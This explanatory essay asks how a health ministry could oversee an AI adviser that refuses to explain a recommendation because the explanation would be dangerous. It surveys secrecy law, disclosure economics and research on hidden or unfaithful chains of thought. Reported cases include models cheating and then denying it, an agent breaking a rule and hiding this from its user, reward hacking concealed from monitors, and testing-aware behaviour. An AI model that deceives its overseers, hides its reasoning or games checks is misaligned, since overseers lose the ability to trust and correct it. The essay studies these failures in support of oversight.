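# Overseeing an AI that withholds its reasons because it says they are dangerous to share

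## The claim that an explanation would be dangerous

An advanced AI system may recommend an action and decline to explain it, claiming that the explanation would do harm. Governments, companies and scientists made such claims long before AI systems did. For example, an intelligence agency may refuse to name the informant behind a warning, and a biologist may leave a method out of a published paper. Such a claim can be true, but it can also hide a mistaken or self-serving reason, or the lack of any reason. Courts, legislatures and scientific bodies have developed procedures for checking these claims without spreading the information, with mixed results. People who oversee an AI system that withholds its reasons will probably start from those procedures.

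Here, the claimant is the agency, company or AI that says it cannot share its reasons. The overseer is the person or body responsible for checking the claimant. Reasons are withheld when the claimant could state its reasons for a decision but keeps them from someone who is affected by the decision or responsible for checking it.

### Information hazards

The usual term for the danger behind these claims is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sets aside the harm done by lies and errors. His typology lists about thirty kinds of hazard, including spoiling the ending of a film, and only a few matter here.

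A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all that a capable developer needs, and even a demonstration that something is possible makes imitation more likely. An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public, because someone who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, and a warning about the worst of them shortens that search. States mostly appeal to what Bostrom calls enemy hazard, the risk that information will make an adversary stronger.

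Refusing to explain an idea can also be dangerous, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom illustrates the allure of secrets with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom's typology also includes embarrassment hazard, the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. By this definition, an agency that hides its own blunder faces an information hazard. A criminal also faces one, from his own point of view, if the police might learn where he is. Showing that an information hazard exists therefore settles very little without also asking whom the information would harm and whether that party deserves protection. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious the hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of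 openness. He does note that policies restricting information "have often served special interests", and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also lists alternatives to secrecy, including tolerating the risk, giving more information when the danger comes from knowing only part of the story, and choosing the format and setting in which people receive it.

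### A health ministry and an unexplained warning

Suppose a health ministry uses an AI system to review the research it funds. The system advises the ministry to halt one line of work at once. When officials ask why, it answers that an explanation would describe a way to cause an outbreak, and that it will not write one down.

The system could be right to refuse. It may have noticed that the planned experiments, combined with published results, point to a method that nobody has yet seen. A memo explaining this would pass through advisers, lawyers and the laboratories, and any of them could leak or lose it. A hostile reader would learn which field to search even from a short public notice that the ministry had stopped the work for fear of an outbreak. A careful human scientist who had found the same thing might well refuse to explain it too.

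The ministry would read the same words, though, if the system had misread a paper and the danger did not exist. It would also read them if the system's developer stood to gain from a competing treatment, if an intruder had tampered with the system, if the system had some aim of its own that the research would obstruct, or if the system had no reason at all for what it said. To tell these cases from justified secrecy, an official would want to look at the method and ask a virologist whether it would work, but the system is withholding the method.

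Officials can learn something from indirect questions, such as which experiments are most dangerous or whether a change of procedure would remove the danger. But each useful answer reveals a little more of the method, so both an honest system and a dishonest one have reason to stop answering early. The ministry cannot avoid a decision by doing nothing, because letting the work continue is also a decision, and a bad one if the warning is true.

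### Unable, unwilling, or selective

The example assumes that the system has a reason and could state it, but from what the ministry can see, that is only one possibility. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), distinguishes technical complexity, where even a system's engineers cannot say exactly why an input led to an output, from deliberate secrecy, where someone chooses to withhold what they know. He places a literacy gap between the two, where an explanation exists but the people who need it lack the training to follow it. Each calls for a different remedy. Technical complexity still allows partial disclosure of what data went in and how the developers tested the system, a literacy gap calls for an expert interpreter, and secrecy calls for someone to test the justification.

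His main case is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT found that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. The important figures were counts of outcomes that the company already had and could disclose without revealing any code.

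That remedy works for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, but the ministry has a single recommendation and no reversal rate to inspect. The excuse is also stronger than the ones Cofone criticizes. He argues that the fear of people "gaming" a disclosed rule justifies secrecy only where they can easily change the relevant facts without really improving their standing, which is rare. The case for keeping a recipe for an outbreak secret doesn't depend on those conditions. The ministry can still ask, as Cofone would ask any vendor who refuses, exactly what this particular disclosure would compromise.

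Cofone's categories are also harder to tell apart when the system is an AI. It may say that it will not explain its advice when it is unable to, because it cannot accurately report the calculation that produced the advice. An official who is refused an explanation therefore cannot rule out that the system is unable to give one. Some current models already keep part of their reasoning hidden, which makes this confusion harder to clear up.

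A system may explain itself only to some people, and the answer to Cofone's question then depends on whether the audience is the public, the people affected or the overseer. The public includes anyone who might want to cause an outbreak, and the ministry cannot tell everyone else without telling them too. The people affected are the scientists whose laboratories would close and, less directly, the patients their work might have helped. The scientists have the most to lose from a mistaken warning and are the most likely to spot the mistake, but some of them could also carry out the method. The ministry, as overseer, might need to show the explanation to only two or three people and could bind them to secrecy, though they may not understand it. A good reason for withholding the explanation from the public may therefore not justify withholding it from the ministry. A system that refuses all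 three audiences is making a much stronger claim, that no one can safely know its reason under any conditions the ministry could arrange.

### Ways of showing a secret to somebody

Institutions seldom accept that larger claim from one another. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2020) describes how the American government gives secret reasons to judges, legislators, allies and its own officials, and it covers several of the standard devices for limited disclosure. At an ex parte hearing, a judge hears one side with the other absent, as when the government seeks permission to spy on a suspected foreign agent. In an in camera inspection, a judge reads the sensitive material in private. A cleared reviewer is someone outside the body making the claim, such as a member of a legislature's intelligence committee, who may see the withheld reasons but not pass them on. Some countries also use a special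 advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who argues for a person barred from seeing the secret evidence against them. A gist is a summary of the withheld material that gives the affected person something to answer. Redaction blacks out part of a document and releases the rest. American courts redacted opinions on detainees at Guantánamo Bay in this way, and only the government, defence counsel and higher courts could read the full text.

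When a court or committee reviews secret reasons, the affected person cannot judge them herself, so she must trust the reviewers to judge them as she would. Deeks, who calls this "transitive trust", concedes that a court may care most about whether an action is lawful when the public would have asked whether it was right.

For the ministry, each of these devices first requires the AI to share some or all of its reason with at least one person.

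### Reasons that only insiders read

Deeks thinks that giving reasons does much good even when almost nobody reads them, though it is fair to doubt this. She compares secret reasons with no reasons at all, and accepts that public ones are almost always better. Much of her argument concerns the effect on the writer. An official who must justify a decision in writing has to gather facts, weigh alternatives and find grounds that colleagues could accept, which rules out purely selfish ones. Judges sometimes say of an opinion that "it won't write", meaning that when they try to write down the reasons for it, they find the reasons inadequate. If the memorandum then goes to several agencies, people with different duties challenge its weak points.

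Giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. Deeks imagines a military chief who explains in secret why he is releasing one prisoner. The officials who read the explanation will expect the same result in the next similar case, and will ask questions if they do not get it. Written reasons may also leak, or be declassified decades later, so officials write them with the public in mind. A former CIA lawyer described putting covert programmes to "the Washington Post test", which asked how Americans would see a programme if it leaked.

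Her evidence for all this is necessarily indirect. It comes from declassified papers, leaks, the accounts of former officials, and general research on reason-giving. For example, work by Edward Stiglitz found that a duty to give reasons changed how people allocated goods on others' behalf. Nobody has compared secret decisions made with reasons to secret decisions made without them.

She also concedes much to the sceptics. An official can treat giving reasons as a formality, and the few readers may share the official's outlook or lack the standing to object. Officials relied for several years on secret Justice Department memoranda that approved harsh interrogation techniques. Giving reasons can amount to choosing from a standard list, as when an official who classifies a document cites only "section 1.4(b)" of an executive order. The public may take comfort from assurances it cannot test.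 Writing reasons takes time, and government lawyers have sometimes agreed that a programme was lawful without agreeing on why. Poor secret reasons may even be worse than none, because they set precedents that outsiders cannot correct.

It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI system. Expert criticism would expose a weak argument from a machine as well as one from an official, provided that an expert gets to read it. If the ministry kept a system's reasons, it could check whether they were consistent from case to case. But officials also worry about their careers, their reputations and leaks, and it would be rash to count on an AI having the same concerns. Deeks also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argued that people criticise their own views in advance when they do not know what their audience thinks, and shift towards the audience's views when they do. An AI system that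 has advised the same officials for months may be very good at predicting what they will find persuasive.

The larger difficulty is that the benefits Deeks describes all come from insiders writing or reading the reasons. In the ministry's case, the insiders are the officials, and they have not read the AI's reasons.

Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, deals with a related problem: state secrecy stops outsiders from seeing what an agency does, and the opacity of AI stops the agency's own people from seeing how a system reached its result. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, praises the book for showing how this thwarts particular overseers. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn whether an AI tool produced a key intelligence report,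 and so may not know which failures to investigate. Deeks proposes a statute that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and require reports to Congress like those for covert action. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI.

Patel doubts that the model fits. A duty to report requires a discrete event, but a system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock. She also asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the material if they had it. The ministry is better placed to evaluate what it is given, since it has one recommendation to consider on one day and can call in a virologist. But the book, as Patel describes it, is mostly about systems that nobody can see into, so it is less useful for a system that could explain itself and declines.

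### Deep and shallow secrets

The ministry at least knows that something is missing. In *Deep Secrecy*, David Pozen (2010) builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. If a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's work, what was said is a shallow secret if she knows the meeting took place and a deep one if she doesn't. Pozen applies this to governments and turns it into a scale. A secret is deeper when fewer people know of it, those people are more alike, and outsiders know less about what they are missing and find out later. The kind of people who know can matter more than the number. In his example of a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister, telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, could be enough to stop it.

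Pozen finds the usual arguments for state secrecy, such as protecting sources or letting officials change their minds in private, much harder to apply to deep secrets, which outsiders don't know exist. Only someone who knows that information is missing can demand it, guess at it or take precautions. Shallow secrets, which outsiders know are being kept, carry a different risk, because thousands of people who know that a plot exists can pool their guesses about its target. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard.

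By this measure, an AI system that openly refuses to explain is behaving better than it might. It could have given a harmless-sounding false reason, such as that the research was poor value for money, or quietly marked down the grant applications until the work stopped. The ministry would then have had no reason to ask questions. Developers who train a system never to refuse openly run some risk of getting this kind of covert deception instead.

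An open refusal can still hide a deep secret. Pozen points out that a secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes it. His example is that during the Second World War every American could assume that the government was developing weapons, but hardly any could have anticipated an atomic one. The ministry believes that the system is withholding something about an outbreak. If the real reason has nothing to do with outbreaks, the ministry has had no notice of it.

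Pozen proposes, in part, publishing the rules of secrecy even where the secrets stay hidden, as the United States does with the executive order on classifying documents. A ministry could likewise announce in advance when an AI adviser may withhold a reason, who must then see it, and how soon. The deadline matters because Pozen gives most weight to disclosure that comes while a policy can still be changed. If the warning was wrong, a reviewer who reads the reason only after the laboratories have closed is too late to save the research.

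## AI models that already hide their reasoning

The health ministry's case is hypothetical. There seems to be no public record of an AI system that recommended a high-stakes action and then refused to explain it because the explanation would be dangerous. Models decline dangerous requests every day, but in those cases the user has asked for the dangerous material outright. However, companies that sell leading models already hide much of the models' written reasoning from users. If a ministry bought an AI adviser today, the seller's arrangements would largely determine who could read the withheld explanation.

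### Who can read the hidden text

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When OpenAI launched o1, its first such model, in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a summary that the model generated.

OpenAI explained why it hid its model's reasoning from users in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It hoped to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. That would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow company policy or to please anyone, and it did not want users to see reasoning without that training. Its other reasons included user experience and "competitive advantage", but it did not say how much each had counted. It admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by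 teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer.

The monitoring argument reasonably supports hiding the reasoning from users while an overseer reads it. The argument from competitive advantage is different, because it mainly protects OpenAI. A rival could train its own model on published reasoning, which in Bostrom's terms is an information hazard for OpenAI but hardly for the public. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that people who build on a model need to see how it handled their instructions, and called hiding the reasoning a step backwards.

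Anthropic reached a similar position in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation for the businesses and agencies whose software uses Claude, no setting gives these customers the raw reasoning. They can request a summary, but on the newest models they get an empty field unless they ask. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Customers still pay by the length of the full reasoning. If someone asks Claude to put its internal reasoning in the answer, several current models may refuse, and the customer's software then receives the label "reasoning_extraction".

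Customers receive the full reasoning in encrypted form. Their software sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that Claude can continue its reasoning. In *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, the blogger 0o_MrPatrick_o0 describes looking for the reasoning in session logs on a personal computer and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

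When Anthropic redacts part of Claude's reasoning on safety grounds, the customer may receive a "redacted thinking" block, which contains only encrypted data, without even a summary that the user or customer could read. AWS associates these blocks with Claude 3.7, but Anthropic's current documentation still lists them. Anthropic can decrypt the blocks, though its documentation describes a server doing this, not staff reading the result.

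Suppose the ministry's adviser ran on Claude, its reasoning spelled out the route to an outbreak, and Anthropic redacted that passage. The ministry would have the explanation on its own computers but be unable to open it. Anthropic would be the one claiming that the reasons were too dangerous to share, since the model had written them down. This is better for the ministry than a model that never wrote its reasons, because a record from the time exists and a reviewer could read it later if Anthropic agreed. But only Anthropic could open it, and the ministry did not choose Anthropic as a reviewer. The company may also know little virology, and it has an interest in its product having been right.

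### What developers let a model leave unsaid

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidelines for how their models should behave, and both allow a model to refuse without giving a reason. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be open about declining and must not present a deliberately weakened answer as a full one, but it does not always have to say why it declined. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly lets a model refuse all or part of a request without explaining itself, as long as it does not mislead the user about whether it has complied.

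Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026, before using it in any training. THE Journal reported that the draft puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement is mostly about obedience, but it also favours a visible failure over a hidden one.

These rules discourage an AI from quietly sabotaging the research, and so keep the secret shallow in Pozen's sense, meaning that people know something is being withheld. They fit best where a user has asked for something harmful and a refusal without reasons would do little harm to an honest person. An official who receives an unexplained recommendation to close laboratories is in a worse position, because she has to either act on it or ignore it.

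In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be transparent about its motives and reasoning with its "principals", a term that covers Anthropic itself, the customer and the user. The official is one of these principals, so Claude should be open with her, but it may also decline to give her a reason. A cleared reviewer who could hear the reason in her place would ease this conflict, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI provides for one in these documents.

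### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Reading the AI's reasoning would help the ministry only if it described what had actually produced the advice. Researchers call such reasoning "faithful". In an early test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. An overseer would most want to know about the hints that told the model it had the answer through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned those in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

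The test covers the situation that worries the ministry, in which something influences the advice but the explanation omits it, though both models are long out of date and a hint in an exam question is a small matter.

Few researchers have studied whether the reasons models give for refusing requests are the real ones. The most suggestive evidence comes from a study with a different purpose, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They examined thirteen open models and found that a single pattern of internal activity in each largely controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers' intervention caused those refusals of harmless requests, whatever reason the model gave. A model's stated reason for refusing can therefore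 differ from the actual cause, though the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

AI models sometimes give ordinary users a reason for refusing that is too vague to assess. In *Silenced by Design*, Kariema El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a published article and a published report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content" without specifying who had blocked it or why. El Touny then tried to place the refusal in a standard taxonomy, which separates things a model cannot do from things it should not do and has a class for information hazards. The refusal fitted three headings equally well: an instruction from the developer, an information hazard, and graphic material. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the same documents without any warning. In another case El Touny collected, ChatGPT declined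 on safety grounds to answer a question about a US government AI plan, then answered it when the user rephrased it.

These are anecdotes, but the test is useful. If three competing products provide the same information, or the same product provides it when the request is reworded, the claim of danger was probably wrong or the filter behind it was crude. The test would help the ministry less, because its system is withholding a method that perhaps nobody else has noticed. If a second model doesn't report a danger, there may be none, or the model may have missed it.

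Asking a model whether it has behaved badly is also a weak test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that its answer hides. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an AI agent, built from an official tutorial, that got an unexpected result from one of its tools. In its chain of thought, the agent recognised an explicit rule and saw that it could obey by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and worked out, in the same text, how to hide this from the user.

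### Reading everything and still missing it

Because of cases like that one, developers have relied on reading chains of thought, usually with a second model as the reader. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used this method to catch reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs, even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model. But they found that if developers punish a model for bad thoughts, it can learn to keep cheating without writing those thoughts down.

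Google has since measured this effect by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking, even though signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track real hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

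In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer might penalise a model whose reasoning spells out a way to cause an outbreak, since hidden text can leak. Google's run suggests that the model could learn to use the method without writing it down. The record of its reasoning would then be safer to store but less useful for checking its advice.

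Models can also do more and more without writing anything. OpenAI used to describe its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor could use the model's chain of thought, in a document that the technology site The Stack quoted. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that such monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

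An outside group estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* that Astra, with no written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. An expert could probably see in much less than half an hour that two published results are dangerous in combination, so a model might now do the same and leave no trace in its text.

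The trend goes beyond one company. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and they are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 pointed out in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the models that left topics out had explicit instructions to do so, and that the institute gave no figure for how often models do this in normal use. Even with those instructions, the models struggled to keep a topic out over very long stretches of text.

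Regulators may hear about this decline without seeing the reasoning itself. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to test and report how well their models can be monitored. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers send that report to the EU's AI Office. A ministry could ask a vendor for the same information before buying. If the result was poor, the ministry would at least know that a model with an empty chain of thought may still have reasoned about its answer.

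Such a report depends on having the right test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, controls what its reasoning shows better than any current model does. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

### What an overseer can do to a model

Unlike a judge who doubts an intelligence agency, an overseer who doubts a model can wipe its memory and ask it the same question again, even a thousand times. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to describe three occasions for such checks: audits before a model goes into use, monitoring while it runs, and investigation after something has gone wrong.

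The ministry could start by giving the system the same files in fresh sessions. If it recommends a halt in only a third of them, the warning looks unreliable. Agreement across sessions is weaker evidence than it seems, because every copy of a model shares the same mistakes, so a thousand identical warnings are closer to one opinion than to a thousand independent ones.

Changing the files is more informative. Officials could swap the name of the company behind a competing treatment, or remove any sign of who would gain from a halt. If the recommendation changed, they would have found a bad reason without learning the dangerous method. They could also remove one scientific paper at a time and note when the warning disappeared. That would show which papers the system was combining, which is part of the secret, so a cleared virologist should probably run this test.

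Officials could also insert old projects whose risks they already understood. With a few hundred such test cases, the ministry could produce the kind of outcome figures that Cofone asks vendors for and learn how often the system raises a false alarm or misses a real danger, at least for familiar kinds of danger. However, the system might recognise the test. The AISI report included evidence that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技.

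Vendors differ in how much of this they let customers do. Anthropic lets customers start as many new conversations as they will pay for, but its newest models reject changes to the settings that control the output's randomness. Those models also check for edits to earlier reasoning turns, so a request to replay a conversation with one earlier fact changed and Claude's later reasoning left in place can fail.

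Other methods try to uncover knowledge that a model withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hold a secret, act on it, and deny it when asked. One model, for example, gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but would not admit to knowing the user's sex. The researchers measured how much various techniques helped a second model, acting as auditor, guess the secret. In most of their settings the best technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the first model's reply and lets that model continue. A model that would refuse a direct question will often complete a sentence that already begins to answer it. Techniques that read the model's internal activity also recovered secrets.

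The models in that study had artificial secrets. Helena Casademunt and colleagues, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but occasionally answered correctly, so they evidently knew the facts. Several fairly simple methods produced more true answers, including showing the model examples of honest answers and training it further to be honest in general, but none eliminated the false answers.

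In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams is a small sample, but the ministry would have the same limited access as the fourth. It would be worse off in one respect, because Anthropic no longer accepts prefilled replies from customers on Claude 4.6 and later models. Outside evaluators sometimes get deeper access, though companies may redact what they publish.

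Vendors have a sensible reason for these locks, since a terrorist could use the same technique as a ministry to recover an outbreak method. If the ministry's experts succeeded, they would also have written down what the system had warned them not to, so they would have to work somewhere secure, with few people present.

The ministry could also use the same tools for a narrower purpose, to check whether the model treats this research as dangerous at all. In the study of censored models, asking a model to classify its own earlier answers as true or false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. A similar check might show that the system did not believe its own warning, without revealing any biology. If the check showed that the system did believe it, officials would still need a virologist to find out whether the warning was correct.

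## What silence tells the person who must decide

Until a virologist has looked at the method, the ministry's officials have only the AI's recommendation and its refusal to explain. The refusal is also evidence, because someone with a good reason usually wants to show it. An official who gets no reason should therefore think somewhat worse of the advice. Economists worked out how much worse in the 1980s, mostly by thinking about salesmen and company managers. The answer depends heavily on whether anyone has a legitimate excuse for staying silent.

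### Why every seller would speak

Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 5, and every grade is equally common. A seller can prove the grade at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay for the average grade, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it. Then the silent goods are the 1s, 2s and 3s, worth 2 on average, so the sellers with a 3 prove their grade too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the sellers with a 2 do the same. Only the sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from proving their grade, so a buyer who hears nothing can safely assume the grade is 1.

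Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, any information that a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable to it. Buyers are suspicious of silence, so sellers disclose even when no law requires it.

The argument holds only if the seller loses nothing by disclosing, and if buyers can check what he tells them, know that he has the information, and draw the right conclusion from his silence. People can only partly check an AI's explanation. A virologist could establish that a method would cause an outbreak, but not that the method prompted the AI's advice, because models sometimes leave the real influence out of their stated reasoning. For the decision about the laboratories, it matters more whether the method would cause an outbreak.

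If all the conditions held, the ministry could ignore every unexplained recommendation, and any system with a decent reason would state it. But some reasons are too dangerous to share, and a ministry with that policy would ignore the warnings based on them.

### An exception for dangerous reasons

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep back forecasts that would move their firm's share price but leave its future earnings unchanged. He answered that investors cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for a manager with none. In a later paper, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, sellers with bad enough news choose to "pool" with sellers who have no news. Buyers would then be wrong to assume the worst of every silent seller.

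The same mathematics applies when the honest silent party has a reason too dangerous to share, provided outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart. Suppose the quality of advice is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a share p of claimants truly cannot disclose their reasons. Assume for now that danger is unrelated to quality, so this group's average quality is 1/2. Everyone else discloses if their quality is higher than the quality the overseer assumes for those who stay silent.

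Call the cutoff x. The silent then consist of the share p, with average quality 1/2, and a further share (1 − p)x who could have disclosed, with average quality x/2. A claimant exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so x must equal the average quality of all the silent:

x = [p/2 + (1 − p)x²/2] / [p + (1 − p)x]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0, and the positive solution is

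x = √p / (1 + √p)

Because of the square root, even a rarely needed exception lets many other claimants stay silent. If 1% of claimants truly need it, √p is 0.1 and the cutoff is about 0.09, so the worst 9% of the others can hide among them. If 4% need it, the worst 17% can. Together, the two silent groups make up exactly √p of all claimants. So when 1% need the exception, 10% stay silent, and nine in ten of those could have explained themselves. Narrowing the exception so that genuine cases fall from 4% to 1% only halves the number of silent claimants.

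A system that cannot explain its advice is closer to Dye's original case of a manager with no forecast, and it also counts towards p. If 1% of recommendations rest on dangerous reasons and another 3% come from systems that cannot explain them, p is effectively 4%.

The assumption that danger and quality are unrelated may be wrong. A system that has found a real route to an outbreak has probably read the literature well, so its advice may be better than average. The person deciding would then think better of silent systems, and more systems with weak advice would choose silence. If the truly dangerous 1% had an average quality of 0.9, the worst 13% of the others would use the exception to stay silent, instead of the worst 9%.

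Explaining can also be possible but somewhat dangerous. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model covers this case, and Smith teaches it alongside Dye's in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose that disclosing lowers every claimant's payoff by c, measured on the same scale as quality. A claimant at the cutoff quality x gets x − c by disclosing and x/2, the average quality of the silent, by saying nothing. The two are equal at the cutoff, so x = 2c. If c is 0.05, the worst 10% stay silent. An overseer can reduce c by offering, say, a secure room or a single cleared reviewer. If a claimant still refuses to explain, the overseer has good grounds to think worse of it than before the offer.

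### The odds for the health ministry

The ministry has to decide whether a particular recommendation is sound. Suppose that 90% of its system's recommendations are sound, and that 5% of the sound ones rest on reasons that are truly dangerous to share. Suppose also that the system claims danger for every unsound recommendation, because a real explanation would expose it. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

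Out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are sound and 100 are unsound. The system withholds its reasons for 45 of the sound ones and all of the unsound ones. An official who receives one of these 145 unexplained recommendations should therefore put the chance that it is sound at 45 in 145, or 31%, even though 90% of all recommendations are sound.

Suppose a cleared reviewer now reads the withheld reasons and tells the ministry only whether they hold up. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the sound claims, about 43 of the 45 remain. The result then depends on how many of the unsound claims the reviewer catches.

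| Share of unsound claims caught | Sound claims approved | Unsound claims approved | Chance that an approved claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 40% | 43 | 60 | 42% |
| 80% | 43 | 20 | 68% |
| 95% | 43 | 5 | 90% |

If a reviewer catches 80% of bad claims, nearly a third of the claims they approve are still bad. If the reviewer catches 95%, an approved claim has a 90% chance of being sound, which is only what the ministry would have assumed had it not considered the AI's silence. The reviewer's rejections are more reliable, since fewer than 3% of rejected claims are sound even when the reviewer catches only 80% of bad ones.

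The 31% depends on the assumptions. It would rise to 64% if 20% of sound recommendations had dangerous reasons instead of 5%, and to 47% if half of the unsound recommendations came with a convincing false explanation instead of a claim of danger. But the ministry would be no better off in the second case, because about one in eighteen of the recommendations it thought it understood would be unsound.

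### How sure an official needs to be

A 31% chance may be enough to act on. Let the benefit be what the ministry gains by following the advice if it is sound, here the harm from an outbreak that it prevents. Let the loss be what following the advice costs if it is unsound, here the research and the treatments that might have come from it. If the chance of soundness is q, following the advice is worthwhile on average when q × benefit is greater than (1 − q) × loss. Rearranged, this means that

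q > loss / (loss + benefit)

If a needless halt would do as much damage as a justified one would prevent, the official needs to be more than 50% sure that the halt is justified. If it would do four times as much, she needs to be more than 80% sure, and the reviewer who catches 80% of bad claims is not good enough. Without a reviewer, she should still halt the work if a justified halt would prevent more than about 2.2 times the damage a needless one would do. She may well conclude that it would, since an outbreak could kill a great many people.

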